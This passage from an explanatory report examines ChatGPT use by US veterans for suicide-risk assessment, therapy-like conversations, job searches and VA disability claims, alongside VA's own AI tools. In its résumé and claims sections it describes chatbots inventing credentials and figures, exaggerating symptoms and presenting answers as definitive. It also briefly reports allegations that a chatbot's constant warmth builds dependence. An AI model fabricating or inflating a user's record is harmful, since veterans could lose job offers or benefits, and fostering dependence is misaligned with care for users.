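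Most of the models' ratings were close to the clinicians'. They differed significantly on three of the eight comparisons:

- The models put Bill's acute risk slightly lower, at 8.2 against the clinicians' 8.7.
- They put the acute risk of "Lupe", whom the clinicians considered the least acute case, at 7.6 against 5.8.
- They put the chronic risk of "Linda" at 5.2 against 3.3.

The models also differed from one another:

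| Model | Average acute risk (1 to 9) | Average chronic risk (1 to 9) | Average level of care (1 = hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 7.05 | 6.80 | 1.25 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 8.73 | 7.58 | 1.00 |
| Gemini | 7.85 | 6.55 | 1.75 |

ChatGPT-4o recommended hospitalization every time for all four veterans. Lauderdale and colleagues saw a danger of needlessly restrictive care, which could do harm if it taught veterans that being honest about suicidal thoughts leads straight to hospitalization. But the clinicians had rated three of the four veterans at high acute risk, and VA's guide indicates that people at that level will probably need to be in hospital. The fourth, Lupe, was at intermediate risk. Because the test included no one at low risk, it can't show whether ChatGPT-4o would have recommended hospitalization for a veteran with mild or passing thoughts of suicide.

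The level of care the models recommended followed their ratings of chronic risk but had no clear relationship with acute risk, even though acute risk determines whether someone is in immediate danger. The researchers suggested that the order of the questions might explain this, since the models rated chronic risk just before choosing the level of care.

None of this is good evidence about ChatGPT today. OpenAI has released many models since July 2024, and the researchers warned that such findings date quickly. The larger problem is that they tested whether models could assess risk when given the facts and told to look for it. A veteran talking to ChatGPT may disclose those facts slowly or not at all, and may have started the conversation to ask about something else. A model that scores Bill correctly when given the facts might still fail to ask about guns, or might agree with him after an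 hour that nothing will improve. A better test would run long conversations with current models and check what they say at each point, including whether they mention the veterans' line.

### Veterans who say a chatbot helped

Casey Elliott, who hunted roadside bombs in Iraq in 2004, gives the best first-hand account of the other side. In *I once made my VA therapist cry* (Elliott, 2026), he describes how he began by insulting Grok, a chatbot made by OpenAI's competitor xAI, for fun and ended up telling it the worst things he had seen in the war. He had been seeing a VA therapist since 2016 but held a lot back, partly because he had once looked up and seen the therapist crying. He could not upset Grok, which responded without pity or shocked silence, and its explanation of moral injury (the lasting guilt of having acted against one's own values) made sense to him.

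The most persuasive part is Elliott's next therapy session. He stopped spending half the time deciding what to leave out, and talked about something he had done in July 2004 that he had never been able to discuss with anyone who wasn't there. Talking to Grok had served as a rehearsal for talking to a person. This kind of help doesn't depend much on the chatbot being right, so it may be more robust than help with a benefits claim.

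At least one veteran has used ChatGPT in a similar way. SOAA's *AI Helps U.S. Marine Corps Veteran Face Iraq* describes a former Marine named Gilbert who first used it to soften his blunt military style in work emails, then began telling it his thoughts about Iraq as he might tell a therapist. He valued being able to use it anywhere, including on a return trip to Iraq in December 2024.

Two stories can't show how often this happens, and people harmed by a chatbot are less likely to write favorable essays about it. Elliott was also unusually safe because he already had a therapist and had a wife at home. He acknowledges that he has heard of conversations with AI that went terribly wrong. A 22-year-old who has just left the Army and has no care in place could have the same conversations and have nobody to discuss them with afterwards. Elliott valued being able to talk for as long as he wanted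 and always get a warm reply, and the states suing OpenAI describe similar qualities as a way of building dependence. Whether these qualities help or harm someone may depend largely on whether that person goes on to talk to someone else.

Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, had promising early results in a small clinical trial, according to PTSD Resolution, a British charity that provides therapy to veterans. Therabot's creator nevertheless estimated that it was at least two to three years from general use and thought it would need constant human oversight even then. PTSD Resolution concludes that people should be wary of general chatbots, which have not been developed with such care. The charity sells no software but has an interest in human therapy. Its reasoning is still sound, because a good result for Therabot is not evidence for ChatGPT.

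### How VA uses AI

VA has been more cautious about letting software talk to veterans. Officials told Nextgov that the AI tools in its suicide prevention work are only for training and supporting clinician-led care, and do not engage with veterans.

The best-known of these tools, REACH VET, is a statistical model, not a chatbot. Since 2017 it has scanned veterans' health records for 61 risk factors to identify the 0.1% at highest risk, whose most recent clinician then contacts them. According to Lauderdale and colleagues, an evaluation found fewer suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions and more completed appointments, but no change in deaths by suicide, possibly because the numbers were too small. REACH VET can take up to two weeks to flag someone, and critics say its risk factors fit white men better than other veterans. It also can't identify new veterans who have never been to VA,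 because it relies on health records, whereas a chatbot can respond to anyone who opens it.

Training therapists is a safer use for a language model, because an implausible reply from a simulated patient makes for a poor practice session but harms no real patient. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a tool that lets therapists practise a treatment for post-traumatic stress with simulated patients, one of them a combat veteran in his thirties. The researchers built these patients on OpenAI's models.

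VA's own clinicians do use general chat tools, however. In January 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned of a potential risk to patient safety from two of them, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Clinicians can enter patients' information into these tools, use the output to support medical decisions and copy it into health records, but the output can leave things out or get them wrong. The review found that VA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve these risks, and that the officials who introduced the tools had not coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety.

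The warning was about a missing process and described no case of harm to a patient. Nieberg (2026) reported reactions to it in *VA watchdog issues warning on AI use by medical staff*. A VA spokesperson said that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make care decisions. Matthew Miller, a former head of suicide prevention at VA, read the memorandum as a call for "stopping of the presses", which goes further than its text. David Shulkin, a former VA secretary who now advises health-care companies on technology, thought the warning was appropriate but no reason for VA to slow down.

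The VA Office of Inspector General published its full findings in June. Its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) reported that VA leaders had compared the chat tools to search engines and put the responsibility on individual users. VA had required human oversight and pre-use testing for a separate AI tool that writes up clinical notes, but not for the chat tools, although staff were using them for similar work. VA also could not trace which entries in a patient's record had come from AI. FedScoop highlighted a finding that officials had put rapid access ahead of "safeguards deemed impractical".

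VA accepted two of the three recommendations and the third in principle. By then its AI teams were talking more to the patient safety centre, and VA was working with the military's health agency to let staff report AI-related incidents through the existing safety system. These modest steps would give VA a way to notice if a chat tool kept leaving suicide attempts out of patient summaries.

A veteran who uses ChatGPT alone has less protection than a patient whose clinician uses VA GPT. The clinician can check a summary against the patient's record and should understand how serious it would be if the summary left out a suicide attempt. A veteran in distress at home reads the answer without a clinician to check it, and OpenAI may never learn of a bad answer unless the veteran reports it.

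## Job-search help and training during the first year

Most of the training OpenAI offered veterans in the program's first year was about finding work. Chatbots are better suited to job searches than to mental health crises, because veterans can usually catch mistakes in their own résumés. It is harder to tell whether the help gets veterans hired, since they compete with other applicants who can also use ChatGPT.

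### What OpenAI teaches veterans to do

The largest piece of training material is a list of 100 example chats, which veterans at OpenAI wrote for other veterans. Each is a ready-made request, some with blanks for a job title or a city, and the user taps one to start. They run from the last year in uniform to the first months in an office:

- Before separation, the requests cover a month-by-month checklist, a budget for the final year, and a comparison of openings in SkillBridge, a DOD programme that lets servicemembers work for a civilian employer during their last months of service.
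- For applications, ChatGPT can replace military terms in a résumé, pick out the keywords in a job description, or draft a message to a recruiter.
- For interviews, it can play the hiring manager, wait for each answer and then give feedback. It can also rehearse a salary negotiation.
- In the new job, it can explain corporate jargon, check the tone of an email, or list military habits that seem odd in an office, such as arriving 10 to 15 minutes early.

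Some of the best requests have ChatGPT ask questions first. One has it ask what the person enjoyed about the military and suggest careers based on that rather than on their military job. This could help a former Army truck driver who never wants to drive a truck again.

Other requests are riskier. Several are for facts that change or are hard to find, such as the job placement rates of cybersecurity bootcamps, and ChatGPT may make up an answer if it doesn't find a good source. Another is for a bank of résumé bullets, each "quantified if appropriate", with no instruction to use only numbers the veteran supplied.

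OpenAI Academy, the company's free training site, adds a video and a written guide. In the video, *ChatGPT for transitioning veterans* (2025), Army veteran David Sperry tells his own story and goes through practical examples. A counter beside Hudson's *AI Ready Veteran* (2025) on the same site showed about 6,200 views of Sperry's video at some point after late May 2026. Even if each view came from a different person with the free year, that is less than a third of the 20,000 who had redeemed it by November. Laura Keenan's guide came out on 31 July 2026. OpenAI Academy's *Veterans*, the page that collects these materials, describes the guide as help with writing a civilian résumé, exploring career paths and preparing for interviews.

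The most careful material is OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT for Career Readiness* (2026), a page of resources for a July workshop with NPower, a nonprofit that trains people for technology jobs. It teaches learners to write requests in four parts: the task, the context ChatGPT needs, the form of the answer, and the facts to check afterwards. One sample request tells ChatGPT to ask about the person's experience one question at a time, then suggest three possible roles and write five "truthful resume bullets", without inventing experience, credentials, metrics or duties. Learners can practise on a made-up career profile and job posting before they use their own. The page advises them to review the results with someone they trust and says that ChatGPT can't guarantee an interview or a job.

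The privacy rules on the NPower page conflict with some of the 100 chats. Under those rules, people should not enter private service records, bank details, medical information or security clearance details. But one chat is a request to analyze the user's evaluation reports and training records, another is to review their credit profile, and a third is to go through last year's earnings and tax refund. The page's stricter advice is better, particularly because OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user turns that off. OpenAI could fix the conflict by putting the page's rules at the top of the list of chats.

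### What the Army's "AI Guy" recommends

The Army has given similar advice. Thomas Easterly, known as the Army's "AI Guy", suggested on a June 2026 TAP podcast that departing soldiers give an AI tool the information in their DD-214, which summarizes their military service. He told them to leave out their Social Security number and other identifiers, then ask which jobs might suit them, what those jobs pay and how likely they are to be hired. He also wanted them to stop seeing AI as an obstacle that kills jobs. Sisk reported the advice in a July article on job coaches for departing troops.

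The first question is a good use of a chatbot, and a soldier can check the answer to the second against job postings. The third is a much weaker use. ChatGPT has no information about who else has applied or what the employer wants, so any percentage it gives is a guess. A DD-214 also contains little about how well someone did a job, and the final version arrives only at separation. A soldier who starts looking a year ahead will need evaluation reports, with names and other sensitive details removed.

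### AI Ready Veteran's five coaches

OpenAI also promotes AI Ready Veteran, a nonprofit in Jacksonville, Florida, that offers veterans and their families free career tools built on ChatGPT. Its founder, Stephen Hudson, spent 20 years in the Navy as a data analyst. He launched the first tools in May 2024, a year and a half before OpenAI introduced the free year.

Each tool is a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with instructions and, if they like, reference documents. ChatGPT reads those instructions before it answers, so a user who types only "I was a Navy electrician" can get a useful follow-up question without knowing how to ask for one. According to Hudson, users register on the nonprofit's website, choose a module and answer a few questions, and the GPT then writes something based on their answers. The five modules are:

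| Coach | What it helps with |
|---|---|
| Military Transition Coach | Matching military skills to civilian roles and planning next steps |
| Career Search Coach | Résumés, cover letters, interview strategies and scripts for negotiating pay |
| Entrepreneurship Coach | Business plans, market research, approaching investors and registering a veteran-owned business |
| Education Coach | Comparing universities and courses, and keeping track of scholarships and financial aid |
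| Family Support Coach | Running a household, family finances and children's education |

OpenAI Academy's *A coach for the hardest career change* (2026) says the tools can simulate a series of interviews, from human resources up to a vice president, and users can practise aloud in voice mode. The transition coach also helps after someone is hired, by explaining how civilian offices handle feedback or how to raise a problem with a manager. Hudson calls the adjustment "a culture shock" for people used to a tight chain of command. The article says nearly half of veterans leave their first civilian job within a year, though it doesn't name the research. If that is right, helping veterans settle into a job may matter as much as helping them get one.

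Preset instructions save effort, but the underlying model is the same and can still make up information. One naval officer saw the platform name companies "looking for people just like her", but she would still have to check the companies' websites to find out whether they were hiring.

AI Ready Veteran had more than 1,000 users by January 2026. OpenAI Academy offers only stories as evidence that AI Ready Veteran works, including one about a veteran who felt better informed about a company than the interviewer was. It gives no figures for how many users found jobs or how long it took them. Hudson himself acknowledges, "I can't get the job for them."

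### A résumé line and how to check it

Suppose that an Army supply sergeant has this line in an old record (the sergeant and all three versions are made up):

*Supply NCOIC, 110-Soldier company. Supervised 2. 100% accountability of $2.4M MTOE property in GCSS-Army; 0 FLIPLs in 18 months.*

Few civilian recruiters could read it. "NCOIC" means the noncommissioned officer in charge, "MTOE property" is the equipment the Army authorizes for that kind of unit, and GCSS-Army is the Army's logistics software. A "FLIPL" is an investigation into whether someone should pay for lost or damaged property. A sound civilian version would be:

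*Ran the supply operation for a 110-person organization and supervised two staff. Tracked $2.4 million of equipment in the Army's logistics software for 18 months, with no losses that led to a financial liability investigation.*

ChatGPT could also produce something more impressive, especially if the sergeant asks for measurable results:

*Certified Supply Chain Professional who led a team of two and managed a $2.4 million budget, cutting inventory losses by 30% in 18 months.*

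This reads like a strong résumé because many strong résumés contain a credential and a percentage. The sergeant has neither. To check it, they can split the line into separate statements and compare each one with the original record:

| Statement | What the record supports | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Certified Supply Chain Professional | Nothing. This is a real industry credential that people earn by examination. | Delete it |
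| Led a team of two | Supervised two people | Keep it |
| Managed a $2.4 million budget | Looked after equipment worth $2.4 million, which is different from deciding how to spend money | Reword it |
| Cut inventory losses by 30% | No investigations in 18 months, and no earlier figure to compare with | Replace it with the real result |

The "budget" mistake is the easiest to miss because the number is right. The sergeant might also shorten the last part of the sound version to "no losses", which would overstate the record, since it shows only that no loss led to an investigation.

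The sergeant should then find a document for each statement that remains, such as an evaluation report, an inventory or a certificate. ChatGPT can help by listing each statement next to the words in the record that support it, but the sergeant must check that the record really contains those words. Practising an answer to an obvious interview question, such as "How did you measure the 30%?", also helps. An employer who discovers a false credential may withdraw an offer, and knowingly lying on an application for a federal job can be a crime.

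Veterans can make some checks without AI. Texas Christian University's *Translate Military Experience into a Job-Winning Resume* recommends the "Crosswalk" tool on O*NET, a government website, which matches military job codes to civilian occupations. The guide also suggests replacing titles such as "Sergeant" or "Commander" with "Director", "Manager" or "Supervisor". Choosing a replacement takes some care, because a veteran can exaggerate even without a chatbot. "Supervisor" is fair for this sergeant, but "Director" would overstate the role.

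### Three veterans in OpenAI's anniversary post

OpenAI published three success stories on Veterans Day 2026, along with its redemption count. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says 20,000 Veterans and Transitioning Servicemembers Have Claimed a Free Year* (2026) summarizes them.

Tilak Bhatnagar, an Air Force veteran, used the free year to prepare for a dozen interviews, explain his military experience to employers and compare job offers. He took a job at a tech company. His case is the most relevant of the three because it covers a whole job search.

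Sadarian Bell, also from the Air Force, started planning more than a year before leaving. He used ChatGPT to turn nearly ten years of military health-care work into a civilian résumé and practised interview answers aloud. He called it "my career coach", but there is no mention in the summary of him finding a job. The offer opens only 12 months before separation, so if Bell used ChatGPT from the beginning of his planning, he must have started with the free version or paid for a subscription.

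ChatGPT helped Kelli Ramirez, a Navy veteran who wanted to be a published author, organize her ideas and work through Amazon's self-publishing process. She has published two books. Self-publishing doesn't require an employer to choose her over other applicants, so her case has little bearing on whether ChatGPT helps veterans compete for jobs.

These stories are good evidence that veterans can use ChatGPT for the tasks OpenAI advertises and that some find it worthwhile, but they don't show how often it helps. OpenAI chose three people from more than 20,000, and most veterans who look for work eventually find it, so the company could have found three happy users with new jobs even if ChatGPT had made no difference to anyone's chances.

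OpenAI could evaluate the offer much better at little cost by surveying a random sample of people six months after they redeemed it, including those who stopped using it. It would still need a comparison group, because veterans who seek out a new tool may be more organized or motivated than those who don't. For example, it could offer extra coaching to a randomly chosen half of new users and see which half found work sooner.

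### Nakasone's argument for giving veterans ChatGPT

The fullest public argument for the offer is Nakasone's *Why AI matters for every veteran* (2025), an opinion article that Fox News ran the day after the launch. It has three steps:

1. Employers increasingly want workers who can use AI.
2. AI makes workers more productive, and it helps newcomers most.
3. Veterans are newcomers to civilian work, so access to ChatGPT will help them compete.

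The author note at the end of the article describes Paul Nakasone as a retired general and former head of US Cyber Command but omits his seat on OpenAI's board. The article promotes an OpenAI product, so it should have disclosed this, although the text does use "we" for OpenAI when describing the offer. Nakasone also says that nearly half of post-9/11 veterans found the transition "harder than they expected". If he means the Pew survey, Pew asked whether readjusting was difficult, not whether it was harder than expected.

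The first step of his argument is probably right, though his numbers are weak evidence for it. He writes that job postings asking for AI fluency tripled in a year, but he gives no source or starting point, so the rise could be from one posting in a thousand to three. He also cites an OpenAI poll in which three-quarters of small businesses said AI skills would be critical to their future.

Finally, he says that more than 70% of business leaders would rather hire a less experienced candidate who can use AI than a more experienced one who can't. *AI at Work Is Here. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2024), a report by Microsoft and LinkedIn, gives a similar figure of 71%. Both companies sell AI products. More importantly, the leaders were stating a preference in a survey, where their answers had no consequences for them. A hiring manager choosing between two real people also has to consider degrees,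 references and whether the person can do the rest of the job.

The second step is based on "research from MIT and Stanford" showing gains of 15% on average and more than 30% for newer workers. This is almost certainly *Generative AI at Work* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company, which introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. During customer chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use or ignore. In the 2023 working paper, agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average, and novice and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more. In the version published in 2025, the average was 15%. The most experienced and skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

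This is strong research, and Nakasone reports the numbers accurately. Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour the explanation that the assistant seemed to pass on the best agents' habits to the newest ones, which also fits his argument. But everyone in the study already had a job, and it measured how fast they worked, so it isn't direct evidence about whether an employer would have hired them.

The result may apply to a veteran who has just started a similar job, with plenty of routine written work and an employer that provides a good AI assistant. It applies less well to a personal ChatGPT account, because the support agents' tool was trained on their own company's conversations. ChatGPT Plus doesn't come with an employer's records, and many employers restrict what staff can paste into it.

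The third step is the weakest because a veteran's chances depend on how good the other applications are. If ChatGPT improves a veteran's application, it can do the same for a recent graduate applying for the same job, and anyone can use the free version. The offer can help veterans who have fallen behind catch up with people who already use AI well, but it can't give veterans as a group much of an advantage.

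If AI lets a company get more work from each newcomer, the company may hire fewer of them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of US payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, including customer support, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Many people leave the military at about that age. AI may not have caused all of the fall, but the finding suggests that what helps newcomers in a job doesn't necessarily help people trying to get one.

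Nakasone compares the offer with the GI Bill and with VET TEC, a VA programme that helped more than 20,000 veterans train for technology jobs. Both paid for training, and the GI Bill often led to a degree that employers could recognize. A ChatGPT subscription instead gives veterans a tool they can use to build skills, but they will have to find their own way to prove those skills to employers.

### Experiments on AI-assisted applications

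The best evidence that writing help gets people hired is *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) by Emma van Inwegen, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton. Their experiment covered nearly half a million new users of an online freelance marketplace. A randomly chosen group got software that pointed out errors and suggested better wording while they wrote their résumés. Employers hired people in that group 8% more often than the control group and were no less satisfied with their work.

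The 8% is a relative increase, so if employers would have hired 100 people from a large group without the help, they would hire about 108 with it. The benefit to any one person is small, but it is a good return on such cheap help.

Van Inwegen and colleagues argue that clearer writing made it easier for employers to see what applicants could do. If employers had instead been using good writing as a sign of ability, the software would have helped weak candidates pass for strong ones and left employers disappointed, but the researchers found no sign of that. Recruiters who can't understand veterans' job titles also have trouble seeing what they can do, so veterans might gain more from a good translation than the average freelancer did from better grammar.

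However, the software in that experiment corrected people's writing rather than composing whole applications, and the experiment took place before ChatGPT existed. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), by Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, uses cover letters from the marketplace Freelancer.com to study what happened afterwards. Before language models were common, employers were willing to pay noticeably more for workers who tailored their letters to the job, because tailoring took effort and better workers tended to make that effort. Once a chatbot could tailor a letter in seconds, employers stopped valuing tailoring.

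Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market to estimate what would happen if written applications no longer revealed anything about ability. Employers in the model hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These simulated results depend on the model's assumptions, but the change in how employers treated cover letters comes from real data.

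The two studies are compatible. Writing help can benefit an applicant when it gives the employer new information, but polish loses its value once everyone has it. This suggests that veterans should use ChatGPT mainly to make their real experience understandable, and spend less time on polished, tailored cover letters. Evidence that a chatbot can't supply should count for more, such as a certificate, a work sample or a former supervisor who will take a phone call. Interview practice may also remain more useful, because the veteran still has to answer the questions.

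Clients on freelance marketplaces often hire strangers for short projects based on a few paragraphs. Most veterans want permanent jobs, for which employers usually hold interviews and check references. Neither study measured effects on veterans separately, so the size of any benefit to them is unknown.

### The job market veterans entered in 2026

Veterans as a group had low unemployment when OpenAI published its success stories. Their rate averaged 3.0% in 2024 and 3.5% in 2025 (Department of Labor, 2026), then fell to 2.7% in October 2026 (Sisk, *October surge in hiring lowers veterans' unemployment to 2.7%*, 2026).

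Unemployment fluctuated in the months between those figures. IVMF's *Employment Situation of Veterans July 2026* (2026), from a veterans' institute at Syracuse University, put the July rate at 4.2% for all veterans and 4.7% for post-9/11 veterans. The post-9/11 rate was 3.5% in August and 4.1% in September, according to Sisk's *Unemployment rate for post-9/11 vets up as job market slumps* (2026). Some of this movement is probably noise, because the numbers come from a household survey that includes few people from any one group of veterans. IVMF warns that rates for subgroups can vary widely from month to month.

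The wider job market then weakened. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4%, which can happen if people stop looking for work. The government also lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

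The low overall unemployment rate for veterans is a poor guide to how people who have just left the military, the group OpenAI's offer is for, are doing. Most veterans in the workforce left years ago, and even the post-9/11 group includes people who have been civilians for two decades. Age is a better guide, though still a rough one. An analysis from May 2026 put unemployment at 11.5% among veterans aged 18 to 24 and 8.4% among other Americans of that age. Young veterans therefore have reason to want help even when the overall rate is low.

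National figures can't show whether ChatGPT is providing that help. About 8.34 million veterans were working or looking for work in 2025. Even if all 20,000 people who redeemed the free year had been unemployed veterans who found jobs through ChatGPT, the veterans' unemployment rate would have fallen by only about a quarter of a percentage point, which is less than it often moves in a month.

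## Benefits claims in 2026, with AI on both sides

A disability claim can bring a veteran monthly payments for decades. VA paid over $195 billion in compensation to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), a statement to Congress by GAO's chief scientist. Some veterans now prepare their claims with ChatGPT, and the VA staff who decide those claims use software that gathers and summarizes the evidence.

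### How a disability claim works

VA Claims Insider's *Can I Use AI for My VA Disability Claim*, a guide from a commercial claims site, lists four things a claim has to prove: a current diagnosis, an event in service, a medical link between the two (a "nexus") and the severity of the symptoms. A decision follows, and sometimes an appeal. For an invented Army mechanic with a bad knee, the steps would be:

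1. Diagnosis: a clinician confirms that the mechanic now has arthritis in the right knee.
2. Event in service: a clinic record from 2021 shows that the mechanic hurt the knee falling from a truck.
3. Medical link: a clinician gives the opinion that the fall is at least as likely as not to have caused the arthritis.
4. Severity: an examiner measures how far the knee bends and records the result on a Disability Benefits Questionnaire (DBQ). VA staff compare it with the department's rating schedule and assign a percentage.
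5. Decision: VA sends a letter with the rating, the date payments start and the reasons.
6. Appeal: the mechanic has up to a year to challenge the decision.

The third step is easier for "presumptive" conditions. VA assumes that military service caused these conditions if the veteran served in certain places at certain times. The PACT Act of 2022 added many presumptive conditions for veterans exposed to burn pits and other toxic hazards.

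A veteran can challenge a decision in three ways. They can request a higher-level review, in which a senior reviewer looks again at the same evidence, file a supplemental claim with new and relevant evidence, or appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where a judge decides. Devlin (2026), who leads VA's benefits arm, told a Senate committee in April that the Board took just over seven months on average for its simplest appeals and under a year for those with new evidence. The average for appeals with a hearing was falling towards two years.

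Choosing the wrong route can waste months. If VA denied the knee claim because no clinician had linked the arthritis to the fall, a senior reviewer looking at the same file would probably deny it again. A supplemental claim could succeed by adding a clinician's opinion that links the two.

Deadlines matter most to people who have just left the military. A veteran who files within a year of separation can receive compensation from the day after leaving, while a later claim generally pays only from around the date VA receives it. Many people will have OpenAI's free year during those same months. ChatGPT could help them by mentioning the deadline, but a mistake about it could cost them money.

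### A rating question with a checkable answer

A veteran with one condition rated at 50% and another at 30% would get VA compensation at a combined rating of 70%, not the 80% they might expect.

VA combines ratings this way because a rating represents the average loss of earning capacity that a disability causes. VA treats someone with a 50% disability as having 50% of their capacity left. The second condition takes 30% of that remainder, or 15 points, so the combined value is 65%. VA then rounds to the nearest ten, with fives going up, to get 70%. For two ratings *a* and *b*, written as fractions, the combined value before rounding is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

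A third condition works the same way, starting from 65 and not from the rounded 70:

| Ratings | Calculation | Combined value | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 50 + 30% of 50 | 65 | 70% |
| 50%, 30% and 10% | 65 + 10% of 35 = 68.5 | 69 | 70% |
| 50%, 30% and 20% | 65 + 20% of 35 | 72 | 70% |
| 50%, 30% and 30% | 65 + 30% of 35 = 75.5 | 76 | 80% |

A third condition rated at 10% or 20% would not increase this veteran's monthly compensation. They may still want VA to recognize it, because it could get worse or count towards a later claim. As an exception to the usual calculation, VA adds a little extra when a veteran has disabilities in both arms or both legs.

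A veteran can put this question to ChatGPT and check the answer by hand. Current models will probably get it right, because the rule is short and many websites explain it. But a correct calculation is little evidence that ChatGPT is right to rate a particular knee at 20% rather than 10%. That rating depends on the examiner's measurements and on how VA interprets its rating schedule.

### What ChatGPT can add to a claim

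ChatGPT is best suited to reading and organizing. It can explain a decision letter in plain English, put years of medical records in date order and find the 2021 clinic visit among them. It can also interview the mechanic about the fall and turn the answers into a clear statement. VA Claims Insider recommends much the same uses and warns veterans not to invent symptoms or submit anything they haven't reviewed themselves.

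ChatGPT could be particularly valuable for comparing documents. NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (2026) describes Paul Rushing, an Army veteran who had a stroke at 54 and believes that toxic chemicals at Fort Polk caused his illness. VA's denial letter discussed medical problems unrelated to his own. It also cited a doctor's finding that his illness had no connection to his service, though he said his doctor had never evaluated that question. Rushing concluded that someone had pasted in text from another veteran's letter. If a veteran uploaded the denial letter and the original claim, ChatGPT could plausibly catch a mismatch like that with very little knowledge of VA's rules.

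ChatGPT can't supply the medical evidence for a claim, because it has not examined the veteran and a medical opinion it writes doesn't come from a clinician. A veteran who needs that opinion has to get it from a doctor or from the examiner VA arranges. ChatGPT also can't act as the veteran's representative, who deals with VA on their behalf and argues the case at a hearing.

ChatGPT may exaggerate even a veteran's statement about their own life. If the mechanic types that the knee hurts on stairs, ChatGPT might write that it causes "constant, debilitating pain". If the examiner then finds that the knee bends fairly well, the exaggeration could make VA doubt the true parts of the statement. The mechanic should check that each sentence is true, as with a résumé, and adjust the privacy settings before uploading any medical records.

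ChatGPT may also make up a rule or repeat one that has changed. In November 2026 the House passed a large package of veterans' legislation that would change how VA rates sleep apnea and tinnitus (Oliverio, 2026, *House passes sweeping veterans benefits bill with polarizing tactic*). If those changes become law, many existing web pages about the two conditions will be out of date, and a chatbot could draw on any of them.

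Woods & Woods, a law firm, says veterans often give ChatGPT a decision letter and ask why VA denied the claim and what to do next. The response may be "presented as a definitive answer", including on whether the veteran can win. The firm, whose business is representing veterans, tried this with only one published Board decision, so its example can't provide an error rate. A useful test would need several hundred real questions, with accredited representatives marking the answers. It should count omissions as well as false statements, because a veteran can lose as much when ChatGPT leaves out a deadline as when it gives the wrong date.

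### Chip's claim

The best-known success is that of "Chip", an 80-year-old Marine Corps veteran of Vietnam and former software developer, who told his story to The War Horse, a military news site. In 2025 he gave ChatGPT his symptoms of post-traumatic stress and a cancer related to Agent Orange, a herbicide the US military sprayed in Vietnam, and asked it to write the narrative for a supplemental claim. He proofread the narrative several times and submitted it. A month and a half later, VA gave him a 100% rating, which raised his monthly payment by $2,000.

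Chip was pleased with the help, and the drafting may well have saved him time. But there are good reasons to doubt that it produced the rating, which he might have received with the same evidence and a plain handwritten statement. VA presumes that Agent Orange caused a number of cancers in veterans who served in Vietnam, so those veterans don't have to argue for the link. Its rating schedule also generally rates active cancer at 100%, regardless of how well the veteran writes. And Chip was already receiving compensation, which means VA had accepted at least one of his conditions before he used ChatGPT.

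The quick decision isn't evidence that ChatGPT helped either, because VA was deciding all claims faster at the time. The average wait fell from about five months at the start of 2025 to under three months by spring 2026.

Chip's case shows that a careful person can use ChatGPT to draft a claim that VA then grants. Testing whether the drafting helps would require comparing similar claims written with and without ChatGPT, including those VA denied.

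### Paid help and the law

Anyone who acts as a veteran's agent or attorney in preparing a claim needs VA accreditation. Federal law also forbids charging for help with an initial claim, although attorneys and accredited agents can charge for later work, such as an appeal. The ban is meant to keep veterans from having to give up part of a benefit to apply for it.

Many companies charge anyway. Air Force Times' *VA's review of disability claims for fraud won't include past filings* (2026) reports that the number of for-profit firms has soared since 2006, when Congress removed the criminal penalties for charging. VA sent cease-and-desist letters to at least 40 companies over ten years, but a letter is a weak deterrent without a penalty behind it. (The website HonestMOS's *Free By Law, Billed Anyway* (2026) calls charging for an initial claim "a federal crime". It is unlawful, but Congress has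 yet to restore the criminal penalties.)

Companies can charge veterans large sums for help with claims. Matt Champion, an Army veteran, told NPR that his brother paid a company nearly $20,000, in an interview carried by LAist's *Artificial intelligence may help to make the VA claims filing process easier*. Another Army veteran told Military Times that Trajector Medical, one of the companies that received a letter from VA, gave him little help and charged him thousands of dollars after he canceled his contract, according to Air Force Times.

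Critics call these firms "claim sharks". Defenders argue that veterans should be free to pay for expertise if the free help is slow or poor. Nichols (2026) made this case in July in *America's veterans deserve a CHOICE*. In *2 veterans battle in court and online over defamation, for-profit claims processing*, Jowers (2026) reported a local official's allegation that one company had attacked veterans service organizations as a "monopoly".

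Two bills in Congress would settle the question in opposite ways:

- Congress Docket's *GUARD VA Benefits Act* (2025) describes a bill to bring back penalties for charging unauthorized fees. Its last listed action was in committee on 18 March 2026.
- PolicyRisk's *CHOICE for Veterans Act of 2025* (2025) describes a bill that would change the accreditation system and regulate fees with limits and standard agreements.

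The House Veterans' Affairs Committee approved CHOICE and rejected GUARD in May 2025, according to the National Association for Veterans Rights (2025), an industry group that welcomed both votes. State lawmakers are having the same argument. Kansas lawmakers will probably consider one bill that would permit for-profit consultants and another that would effectively ban them, Hills (2026) reported in November in *'Claim sharks' can charge Kansas veterans high fees to help file*.

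### Whether ChatGPT falls under these rules

Congress wrote these rules for people and firms, and they fit a general chatbot awkwardly. The ban on fees is the easier part to apply. Someone with the free year pays nothing, and someone who later subscribes pays $20 a month whether or not they use ChatGPT for a claim. OpenAI therefore isn't charging for help with the claim in any ordinary sense.

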